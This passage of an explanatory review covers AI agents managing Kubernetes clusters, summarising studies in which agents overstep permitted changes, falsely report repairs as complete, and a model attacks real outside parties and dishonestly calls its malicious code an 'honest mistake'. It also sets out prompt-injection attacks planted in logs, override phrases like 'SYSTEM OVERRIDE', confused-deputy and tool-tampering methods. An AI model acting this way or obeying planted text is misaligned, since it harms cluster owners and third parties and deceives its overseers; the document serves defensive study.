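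In 448 runs, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. At least 261 of these changes affected a different subsystem from the one with the fault. These counts are approximate because the paper's totals for failed runs differ by about 5%. The agents already had restricted access to the cluster, but it evidently still allowed changes that were unnecessary for the repair.

Agents also failed 672 of the 1,638 runs in which they made every change in the reference solution. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by making another change after the correct one. In 38 runs, it set a database connection limit correctly and later raised it too far.

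False reports of success were also common. On tasks with more than one fault, the agent made only some of the necessary changes in 595 runs and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. In a side experiment, Fu and colleagues made a database fault return about once a second, so that no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write happened to work before the fault returned. A script that checks the cluster only once, immediately after a change, could wrongly report success for the same reason.

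Agents are much more likely to act on the wrong target when a request is vague, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, some naming the exact object and others using only a phrase like "the old one". When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs if the request named the target exactly, but in only 9% with the vaguest targets. The agents could have asked which object the user meant, but they often guessed.

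Between 27% and 46% of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, involved a wrong target or an overly broad action. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64%) as when the damage would be contained (66%). The study used a simulated kubectl, many of its tasks involved other software such as Git, and two of its three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small. Stronger models may guess less, but any model has the same problem when a request doesn't specify a namespace.

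Models can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong fix. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave models logs and other data from 302 incidents in a test online shop running on Kubernetes and asked them to choose a recovery action. Models with access to retrieved reference material chose an invalid action in 40% to 62% of the cases where they had correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault. For example, a model might respond to a name resolution fault by restarting the service, which interrupts it without fixing the fault.

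These rates partly reflect how the benchmark defines a valid action. A fixed rule given the correct diagnosis every time still produced an invalid action in 40% of cases, because the benchmark requires details that the diagnosis doesn't contain. Many of the invalid actions would be useless rather than destructive.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested whether agents did more harm than good. They injected about sixty overlapping faults into a live cluster over an hour and called each agent every two minutes. This was deliberately harsher than normal production conditions. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. One simple agent design took 22% of its actions outside the affected part of the system with Kimi K2.5, and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

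Tian and colleagues also ran the same faults without any agent. When the model was Kimi K2.5, disruption to users was 32% higher with Codex than with no agent, and 50% higher with the worst method. When the model was GPT-5.6 Luna, disruption was 14% lower with Codex and 6% lower with that other method. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so the percentages are uncertain, but an agent that can change a cluster may leave its users worse off than having no agent.

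## Manipulated code: instructions planted in logs and cluster data

An attacker can influence the code an agent writes without access to the agent or the cluster. A model reads instructions and data as one stretch of text, so a sentence in an error log can have the same effect as a sentence from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text where the model will read it later instead of typing it into the chat.

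### From a web request to a harmful script

Suppose the online shop has an agent that investigates alerts. An attacker requests a product on the shop's website but enters a sentence in place of the product number. In it, the attacker claims that the shop's errors come from a faulty login check and that the documented fix is to switch the check off.

The shop has no such product, so it writes an error to its log. Applications often log the input that caused an error, because engineers need it to find the fault. The attacker then sends a few hundred more bad requests, and the rising error rate sets off an alert that starts the agent.

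The agent fetches the logs of the `web` pods and adds them to the model's context. The model's task is to find a cause and a repair, and the attacker's sentence contains both. The model writes a Python script that changes the setting in the Deployment, and the agent runs it. The API server accepts the change, even though the attacker never had a credential for the cluster, because the `patch` request carries a valid token for the agent's service account and RBAC allows it.

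Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Any of these steps can fail. The application might log only an error code. The CNCF's example agent reads logs only from pods that are not running, so it would miss a bad request that a healthy pod rejected. The model may ignore the sentence or recognise the attack, and the service account may lack permission for the change.

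### Who can write the text an agent reads

Podala Narasimha lists logs, events, annotations and ConfigMaps among the places where an attacker could plant instructions. In KubeFM's October 2026 interview *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, Andrew Martin, who runs the security consultancy Control Plane, adds alerts and pod names.

| Data | Who can write it | Limits on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pod logs | The program in the container, which may copy text from outside users' requests | Depends on what the application logs |
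| Events (short reports about an object, such as a failed start) | Kubernetes' own components and any account with permission to create events. Some messages repeat a container's output, for example from a failed health check | Deleted after an hour by default |
| Annotations (free-text notes attached to an object) | Anyone with permission to create or change the object | 256 KiB per object |
| ConfigMaps | Anyone with permission to create or change them in that namespace, often including automated release systems | 1 MiB each |
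| Pod names | Anyone who can create pods, directly or through a Deployment | Lower-case letters, digits, hyphens and dots |

Outsiders can usually plant instructions only in the logs, since the other entries require some permission in the cluster or control of a container. But limited access may be enough for an attack if the agent has broader permissions. For example, a contractor who can edit ConfigMaps only in `shop-test` could plant instructions there for an agent that can change Deployments in every namespace.

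Agents also read documents from outside the cluster. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) considers runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow during a failure. Many people can edit a company wiki, and an agent that consults it may treat anything written there as official guidance.

### False repairs planted through a website

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the attack for someone who knows nothing about the target's internal systems. The program explores a website to find the pages and forms that accept input, then sends requests with the planted text in every field it can safely change, including headers, cookies and the addresses of pages that don't exist. On a test social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 logs or other monitoring records.

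The planted text explains the errors and proposes a repair. In one example, it blames missing pages on an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls. The text offers the model an easy way to finish its task instead of telling it to abandon the task. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking".

They tested the attack on the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The agents used two designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read logs, metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of a request's path through an application), and run shell commands. An alert started the agent after more than 100 web errors in a minute, and the attack produced these errors.

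The attacker had three possible aims: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. Five runs of each combination made 180 trials, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of them.

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

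The hotel service was the hardest target because outside text reached only its traces, as part of a web address. The address encoding garbled the text, and agents often ignored it. The paper reports 13 failures in the hotel's 60 runs, which would make the success rate 78%. In the online shop, only 5.5% of the requests left the text in a record, but the attack still usually worked, so a few planted entries can be enough.

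The attack also works without an alert. In another test, Flash with GPT-4.1 looked for problems on a schedule, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the false diagnosis. Details like this make the repair more convincing to whoever has to approve it.

The 90% figure measures how often the agents proposed a repair that matched the attacker's aim, not how often a break-in was completed. Another model, o4-mini, judged the matches, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The agents did not write Python for the Kubernetes API, so the figure does not show how often these attacks would succeed with generated code.

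### LogJack: commands hidden in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests what agents try to run after reading planted text. The benchmark has 42 texts, called payloads, stored in Amazon's cloud service AWS as application logs, error reports, build output and similar records. Twenty-six carry a harmful command, six are meant to make the agent run an attacker's program, and ten are harmless controls.

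Some payloads contain an obvious phrase like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others refer to an invented runbook or standard procedure, or split the command across several lines. Attackers use them for purposes such as gaining permissions, copying out data and changing settings.

Shah gave eight models tools to read these records and run AWS and shell commands, and tested each model with three prompts. The "active" prompt stated that the model could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added an instruction not to execute fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt instructed the model to carry out any fix it found. Shah ran each model on each payload five times under each prompt, for a total of 160 attack runs and 50 control runs per model and prompt.

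In the table, a model "ran the planted command" if its first dangerous command matched the payload word for word. All columns except the third refer to the active prompt.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command under the passive prompt | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
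| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the models not to execute fixes almost eliminated the attack for seven of the eight. But Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs, and nothing outside the model enforces the instruction. The instruction also doesn't suit an agent whose job is to make repairs. Read-only permissions would stop changes to the cluster whatever the model decided.

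On the six payloads that try to run an attacker's program, switching from the active prompt to the encouraged prompt raised GPT-4o's successes from 22 to 28 of 30 runs but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. Six of the eight models ran such a program at least once under the active prompt. Neither Claude model did so under any prompt.

The last column shows that an agent can run dangerous commands without an attacker. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of its 50 runs on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nine, a slightly higher rate than on the attack payloads, so the results in the second column can't all be attributed to the planted text. The passive prompt reduced these cases to zero for every model.

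Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command. On the attack payloads, it recognised an injection in 115 of 160 runs but ran dangerous commands of its own in 31. The planted text probably influenced these decisions, since the model never ran a dangerous command on harmless logs.

Recognising part of an attack may not stop it either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

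LogJack is limited evidence about Kubernetes. It tests AWS and shell commands, and its software intercepted every dangerous command before the command could run. The software identified these commands with text patterns that nobody had checked for accuracy, and it ended a run after the first match. Shah wrote the payloads by hand and placed them directly in AWS, so the benchmark does not test whether an outsider could get text into a log. The tests took place on 9 and 10 April 2026, and all eight models are now well behind the current ones.

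### Crude and disguised instructions

How well these attacks work depends heavily on their wording. Pasquini and colleagues replaced their false repairs with ten well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They tried each phrase three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised an attack in more than half of these runs.

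GPT-4o showed the same contrast in LogJack, resisting a payload marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five runs but executing a command attributed to an invented standard procedure in all five. Devstral 2 justified one planted command with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs".

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o-mini analysed security logs. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless, but text falsely attributed to a security administrator did so in 68% of cases when the prompt had no defences.

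When the model had to summarise a log instead of labelling it, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict worked 96% of the time. The summary usually left out the attack or played it down without explicitly calling it harmless. An agent that summarises logs before writing code could therefore lose the evidence of an attack in the summary.

Patel and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2.5-14B a poisoned runbook while it diagnosed faults on a live Kubernetes cluster. The runbook contained an instruction to delete the namespace, but the model did not recommend this in any of 20 runs. This offers limited reassurance, because the runbook also included an open instruction to ignore previous instructions, the kind of wording that also failed in the other studies. The system could only give advice, so the test did not show what an agent with write access would do.

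An attack on the token-leaking flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes can start with text planted in a pod's log. GitLab's advisory reports that the full attack worked on a live test cluster with Claude Haiku as the agent. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In mcp-server-kubernetes* reports that the planted text led the agent to call `kubectl_generic`, the tool that accepts any kubectl command.

An earlier flaw in the same server let an attacker add shell commands to a tool's input. OSV, a public database of software flaws, again lists pod logs as one route for this attack. These cases show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds, and both involve pre-written tools rather than generated code.

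### Filters and sanitised logs

Several companies offer filters that look for prompt injection in text before a model reads it. Shah tested four of them on LogJack's 32 attack payloads. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source filter from ProtectAI each detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never checked the logs.

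The three filters that did check them recognised the same payloads once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah says the filters missed the payloads in the logs because timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like normal operational text.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results when they tested three detectors on their false repairs. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a log is safe, but an alert from any of them is worth investigating.

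Patel and colleagues' filter rejected the poisoned runbook in all 80 analyses in which the filter was active. It uses a short list of patterns written for that kind of text, and the researchers acknowledge that it would miss a subtler version, such as a claim that standard practice is to recreate the namespace.

Pandey and Bhujang tested simpler measures that developers can add to the prompt or the software around it. Without defences, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Labelling log fields as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and removing suspicious phrases as well reduced it to 13.2%. Labelling the fields and limiting the model to a few fixed answers reduced it to 11.8%. Even at that rate, an attacker who can keep sending requests may eventually succeed.

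Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text instead of detecting attacks. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends requests containing a unique marker to every known page and form. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and traces for that marker to find where outside text can appear.

A language model writes a pattern for each kind of record, and AIOpsShield tests the pattern automatically. During operation, AIOpsShield replaces the outside text with a placeholder such as `User#12`. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can read the original log.

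None of the earlier attacks succeeded when they were repeated with AIOpsShield in place. The defence also had little effect on ordinary work. Flash with GPT-4.1 solved 18 of 36 benchmark runs without it and 17 with it. However, these runs covered only two applications, and faults that depend on exactly what a user typed would probably be harder to diagnose with that text removed.

AIOpsShield can fail if the defender misses a form, if a record has no regular structure, or if the generated pattern is wrong. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the patterns. The defence also covers only text that outsiders can write through the application, so it would not remove text that a contractor puts in a ConfigMap or that a malicious tool returns.

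Podala Narasimha suggests splitting the agent in two. One part reads the logs and has only read-only tools, while the other plans changes and never sees the raw text. The first part passes the planner a structured summary, which the planner treats as quoted data. This should stop instructions planted in a log entry from reaching the planner directly, but a false diagnosis could still get into the summary.

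### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4.1 resisted the false repairs better than GPT-4o, and current models may do better still. A result from November 2026 is relevant here, but it comes from simulated security alerts, not from an agent that manages a cluster.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models decide which alerts needed a human analyst. The models dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks they reviewed, and more when the attacker had written an innocent explanation into the log fields. A fixed rule that let the model close only low-risk alerts recovered about a third of the dismissed attacks, but attackers who adapted their explanations could still get past it.

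Canale then built a complete system around Gemini 4, with a policy that sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. An adaptive attacker tried to hide seven of the attacks left for the model to decide and failed every time. Seven cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the policy had already sent 80% of the detected attacks straight to analysts.

The equivalent test for Kubernetes agents would plant instructions in logs, events, annotations and ConfigMaps and measure how often the agent follows them. Podala Narasimha proposed such a benchmark as future work in October 2026.

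### What generated code adds

None of these experiments had a model turn planted text into Python for the Kubernetes API, so the effect of planted text on generated code can only be inferred. LogJack's payloads contain complete commands that a model only has to copy. An agent that writes code could start from a vague aim, look up the names of the relevant objects and work out the calls itself, so the attacker would need to know less about the cluster.

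An attacker can also spread the planted aim across ordinary-looking logic. Suppose a NetworkPolicy, an object that controls which pods may communicate, allows only the `web` pods to connect to the shop's database. The attacker plants a note claiming that old network rules cause timeouts and that the usual fix is to remove them before a restart.

The model might write a script that finds the date of the last release, lists the network rules, deletes those created before that date, restarts `web` and counts the healthy pods. Each step fits the supposed repair. The script would expose the database if the one rule protecting it was created before the last release, but the rule's age does not appear in the code.

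Shah suggests checking an agent's commands before they run, because dangerous ones often contain recognisable patterns. A script that chooses its targets from cluster data contains fewer of these patterns. Martin recommends making models answer in a fixed format that ordinary software can check. This doesn't work for generated code, and neither do typed tool parameters, because a whole Python program has no short list of valid values.

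Generated code can also reduce the risk by keeping log text out of the model's context, for example when a script returns only the number of errors. But this works only while scripts return no free text, and the model often needs the error messages to find a fault.

Saved tools could make a single injection last much longer. In KubeIntellect's first version, the model writes each tool's code with earlier steps in its context. If one of those steps read a log containing planted instructions, the new tool could carry them out. The automatic checks would probably miss this, and another user might call the tool weeks later, after the log entry is gone.

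The closest evidence comes from agents that save notes instead of code. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and stored the page's instructions in memory. The agent later recalled them on other websites and bypassed permission checks.

A saved function runs the same code whichever model calls it, whereas a saved note has to influence the model each time the model reads it, so a better model might ignore the note.

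## Malicious code: hostile users, altered tool files and harmful acts by the model

An attacker who can use the agent directly can request a harmful script instead of planting instructions in a log. Whether the attack works then depends largely on whose permissions the script runs with.

### A user with fewer rights than the agent

Suppose a contractor's account can only read pods in `shop-test`. The contractor tries to delete the Deployment `web` in `shop`, and the API server returns status code 403. The contractor then asks the company's agent to remove an old Deployment called `web`. The agent also serves the operators, so its service account can delete Deployments in every namespace. The model writes a correct script, and the server accepts the deletion.

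This is the same confused deputy problem as with planted log entries, except that the instruction comes from a legitimate user, so a filter has no suspicious log text to find. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

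The script authenticates to the API server with the service account's token. The contractor's chat login goes only as far as the agent, so the request doesn't contain the contractor's name and the API server never applies the contractor's RBAC rules.

| How the deletion request arrives | Whose permissions the server checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the contractor's own account | The contractor's | 403 |
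| Through the agent | The agent's service account's | Accepted |
| Through the agent, with the contractor's identity passed on | The contractor's | 403 |

The audit log has the same gap, because it names the service account and not the person who asked.

An agent can pass on the user's identity by sending the user's token with each request. It can also use Kubernetes impersonation, adding a header that names the user. The server checks whether the agent's service account may impersonate that user, then applies the user's permissions instead of the account's. The audit log records both the account and the user.

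Impersonation is harder to rely on when a model writes the code, because the script can set the impersonation header itself. It can omit the header and use the service account's own permissions, or name an operator and get the operator's permissions. An RBAC rule can list the users the account may impersonate, but an agent that serves both contractors and operators needs both on the list. It is safer for a separate program to add the header after the request leaves the script, provided the script has no other route to the API server. Sending the user's own token instead means the script doesn't choose which user to name, but a malicious script could copy the token.

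KubeIntellect's security documentation describes the service account's RBAC rules as the outer limit on what generated code can do. That limit is the same for every user of the agent, even those who have few rights themselves. The documentation also names user approval as the main defence against someone who phrases a request so that harmful code looks harmless. But the approval prompt appears in that user's own chat, and a hostile user will accept it. Approval helps here only if it comes from someone else who has the right to make the change.

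If the agent passes on each user's identity, the contractor can't delete `web` directly, but might still get a harmful saved tool registered under a harmless-sounding name. If an operator calls that tool a week later, its code runs with the operator's permissions.

A permission check is much more dependable than counting on the model to refuse a harmful request. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tested a platform on which customers could build agents from ready-made tools, including a Python interpreter (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Acting as a customer, they asked for code that would open a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone on an outside computer type commands on the machine running the code. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

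The code ran in a poorly isolated Kubernetes container that could connect to any outside address and access sensitive resources on its host. The testers found certificates and the addresses of internal services there. Files also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

Customers could also write their own Python tools and run them from a debugging screen without involving the model, so a stricter model would not have stopped the testers. The test covered one platform, and the paper does not report how often the model complied. The testers describe access to the container and its surroundings, but no requests to the Kubernetes API.

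### Saved tools that change after approval

An intruder who can edit the agent's saved tools can insert malicious code without getting the model to write it. KubeIntellect's first version stores its generated tools as Python files on a persistent volume. Someone with write access to that volume could add a few lines that read Secrets to a tool that a user has already approved, such as `list_pods_by_restart_count`. The tool would keep its name and description and still return a correct list of pods.

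KubeIntellect guards against this with a checksum. As soon as it saves a tool, it runs the file through SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. KubeIntellect stores the hash in its tool registry, which is in a PostgreSQL database rather than on the volume with the files.

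Whenever the application starts or reloads its tools, it hashes each file again and compares the result with the registry. If the two differ, it skips the tool and logs an error. This prevents an intruder who can access only the volume from running altered tools, and it also catches storage faults and accidental overwrites. The intruder can still disable a tool by changing one character, and the agent may then have to write new code when someone next needs that tool.

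A match shows only that the file has the same contents as the one whose hash is in the registry.

| What happened | Result of the next checksum |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Match |
| An intruder changed the file | Mismatch, so KubeIntellect skips the tool |
| An intruder changed the file and its hash in the registry | Match |
| A script changed the function in the running program's memory | Match, because the file is the same |
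| The code was already harmful when the user approved it | Match |

SHA-256 uses no secret key, so an intruder who can write to both the tool files and the registry can alter a file, hash it and store the new value. Keeping the registry in a database makes this harder only if the intruder lacks access to the database. KubeIntellect needs write access to both the files and the registry to save tools, and it runs new scripts inside its own process. A malicious script could therefore use its test run to alter an older tool and update the hash to match.

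A digital signature would be harder to forge, because creating one requires a private key. The key would have to stay outside KubeIntellect's process, for example in a separate service that signs a tool only after someone has approved it. After checking a file's hash, KubeIntellect also scans the file for forbidden imports and calls. The scan might expose a crude alteration, but the extra lines that read Secrets need only the Kubernetes client, which the tool already uses.

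Many saved tools are unsafe from the start, even when nobody intends harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair built around a different type of vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and could write and save a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file path pointing outside the chosen folder, and so could overwrite system files.

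Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The saved tool was vulnerable in about 35% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, a fault that inspecting the file cannot reveal. On Kubernetes, for example, a clean-up tool might be safe in a test namespace, where every Job is disposable, but not in `shop`.

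The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. Each model had 25 cases, so one case changes its score by four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the best score, also judged all the runs, including its own. The tasks didn't involve Kubernetes, and all eight models are now old. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a tool before saving it and having a model reassess the tool's safety each time it is reused, but they didn't test either measure.

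### Invented and compromised packages

A tool's checksum doesn't cover the packages the tool imports. When Python imports a package, it runs the package's code with the same access as the script. A malicious package can therefore use the service account's token even if every line of the script is harmless.

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, as Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of AI-assisted programming. An invented name normally causes only an import error, but many coding agents can install packages themselves. An attacker who notices that models tend to invent a particular name can publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The next agent that invents the name will install the attacker's code, and the script may run without an error.

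A real package can also become dangerous, for instance if an attacker takes over its maintainer's account. Shao and colleagues tested whether models detect harmful code in outside software, using GitHub projects instead of PyPI packages. They hid malicious code in eight popular projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The six models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the samples.

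Telling the models to assess a project's safety first raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%. Both models still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. These agents received the project's code as text. An agent that only installs a package may never read its code, so it is even less likely to notice that the package is malicious.

An agent that manages Kubernetes can avoid most of this risk, because its scripts need little beyond the official client and Python's standard library. Its developers can supply a fixed set of packages, at versions they have checked, and prevent scripts from installing others.

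### When the model itself attacks

A language model can also publish a malicious package itself. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI during a security exercise and compromised a real security company (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*). The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

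Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this case and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity. This suggests that such attacks are rare across Anthropic's records, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone.

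The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. The target was not a Kubernetes cluster.

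According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then found that a server in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*. The model planned to put malware into a GitHub project and wait for the server to download it, but the project it chose belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

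Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It was still trying when it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

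The developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled them. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain it.

### Why warnings did not stop the attack

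During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They replayed the run from just before the model submitted its code, using simulated tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. In each replay, they edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when its context fills up, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

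With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" was far more effective than adding evidence of harm, and reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples (12%).

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task. For example, Mythos 5 saw that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such files. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" also contributed, because the model's notes and earlier actions made it seem that someone had already approved its plan. An agent that works on a cluster for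 hours may depend on its own summaries, and could carry forward a false assumption about what it is allowed to change.

These results partly support having a model review each script separately, since Mythos 5 was better at judging its plan when it was not in the middle of the task. However, a reviewer that also reads the agent's reasoning could accept the same false justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have missed the PyPI attack for that reason.

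### How common the behaviour is

To see whether other models behave this way, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
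| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test of their behaviour. The newer Claude models considered whether they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason: it described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently on a real network.

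The rates from these tests don't apply directly to an agent that maintains a cluster, because the tested models were told to break into something and ran without their usual filters. A maintenance agent normally has a harmless task and may have those filters.

More worryingly, when Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 abandoned an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email account. A script on a cluster faces fewer obstacles if its service account has broad permissions, because it already has a valid token and no maintainer has to accept its changes. For example, an agent that gets a 403 while repairing the shop could search the Secrets it can read for a credential with more permissions instead of reporting that it lacks permission.

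One agent in AISI's July test also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. An agent on a cluster could influence later sessions in a similar way through a shared list of saved tools. If the agent registered a harmful tool and a user approved it, the tool would pass the checksum check every time it loaded.

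## Deletion and data loss

Buggy, manipulated and malicious scripts can all send the same delete request. Deleting one object can cause Kubernetes to delete others that weren't in the request, so the amount destroyed depends on which object the script deletes.

### How one deletion spreads

The Deployment `web` owns ReplicaSets, which own the pods. Each owned object has an owner reference, a field that identifies its owner. When an owner no longer exists, a program called the garbage collector deletes the objects it owned. A single request to delete `web` therefore also removes its ReplicaSets and all its pods. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* calls this cascading deletion.

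By default, the API server removes a Deployment immediately, and the garbage collector removes its dependents in the background. A script can instead have Kubernetes delete the dependents first or leave them running without an owner. But if a Python call deletes a Job without specifying one of these modes, the server leaves the Job's pods behind.

Engineers often delete a pod to restart it, which is fairly safe for `web` because Kubernetes replaces the pod. Deleting the ReplicaSet has no lasting effect, since the Deployment's controller creates another. But deleting the Deployment removes the declaration, so no controller will replace the pods. Rollback can't restore it, because Kubernetes keeps a Deployment's earlier versions in its ReplicaSets and deletes those too.

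| A script deletes | Kubernetes also removes | What comes back by itself |
|---|---|---|
| One pod of `web` | Nothing else | A replacement pod |
| The ReplicaSet | Its pods | A new ReplicaSet with new pods |
| The Deployment | Its ReplicaSets and pods | Nothing |
| The namespace `shop` | Every object in the namespace | Nothing |
| The definition of a custom resource type | Every object of that type, in all namespaces | Nothing |

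Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* warns that deleting a namespace "deletes everything under the namespace!" After the API server accepts the request, a controller deletes the contents using its own permissions, so a service account that may delete namespaces but not Secrets can still destroy every Secret in the `shop` namespace. An administrator who reads only the account's rules for Secrets would miss this.

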